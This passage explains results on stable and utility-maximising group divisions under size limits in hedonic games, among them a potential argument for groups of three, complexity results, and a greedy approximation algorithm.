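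A short argument shows why. Start by forming groups of three mutual friends until no more can form, and leave everybody else alone. The members of these groups have two friends with them, the most they can have, so they will never leave. Any group that breaks away must then be one of two kinds:

- two friends who have no friends in their present groups
- one agent with at most one friend in its present group, together with two friends who have none in theirs.

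In both cases, at least two friendless agents gain a friend. At most one agent can become friendless, because at most one mover leaves any friends behind, and that mover leaves only one. Each breakaway therefore reduces the number of friendless agents, so the breakaways must end.

When groups can have four members, the number of friendless agents can rise. Three agents who each have one friend in their current group might leave to form a group of three mutual friends, which could leave all three of their old partners friendless. Levinger and colleagues left open whether the core can be empty for limits above three. In more than 100 million simulated games, a simple procedure always found a core stable division, which suggests that any counterexample is rare or large.

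If friendships differ in strength, the core can be empty even when groups are limited to three agents, and deciding whether it is empty is NP-hard for every size limit of at least three.

The results are similar when every group must have exactly three members. McKay and Manlove (2021), in *The Three-Dimensional Stable Roommates Problem with Additively Separable Preferences*, proved that if all values are 0 or 1 and symmetric, a stable division exists and can be found in polynomial time. Without symmetry, a stable division may not exist even if all values are 0 or 1, and deciding whether one does is NP-complete.

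Size limits also make it hard to find the division with the highest global utility. A polynomial-time algorithm can find it when the limit is two, but for any larger limit k the problem is NP-hard, even if all friendships are equally strong. Levinger and colleagues give a fast method that first pairs up as many friends as possible, then repeatedly matches single agents with groups that include a friend of theirs. With equally strong friendships, it achieves at least 1/(k − 1) of the maximum utility, or a third for cars that hold four.
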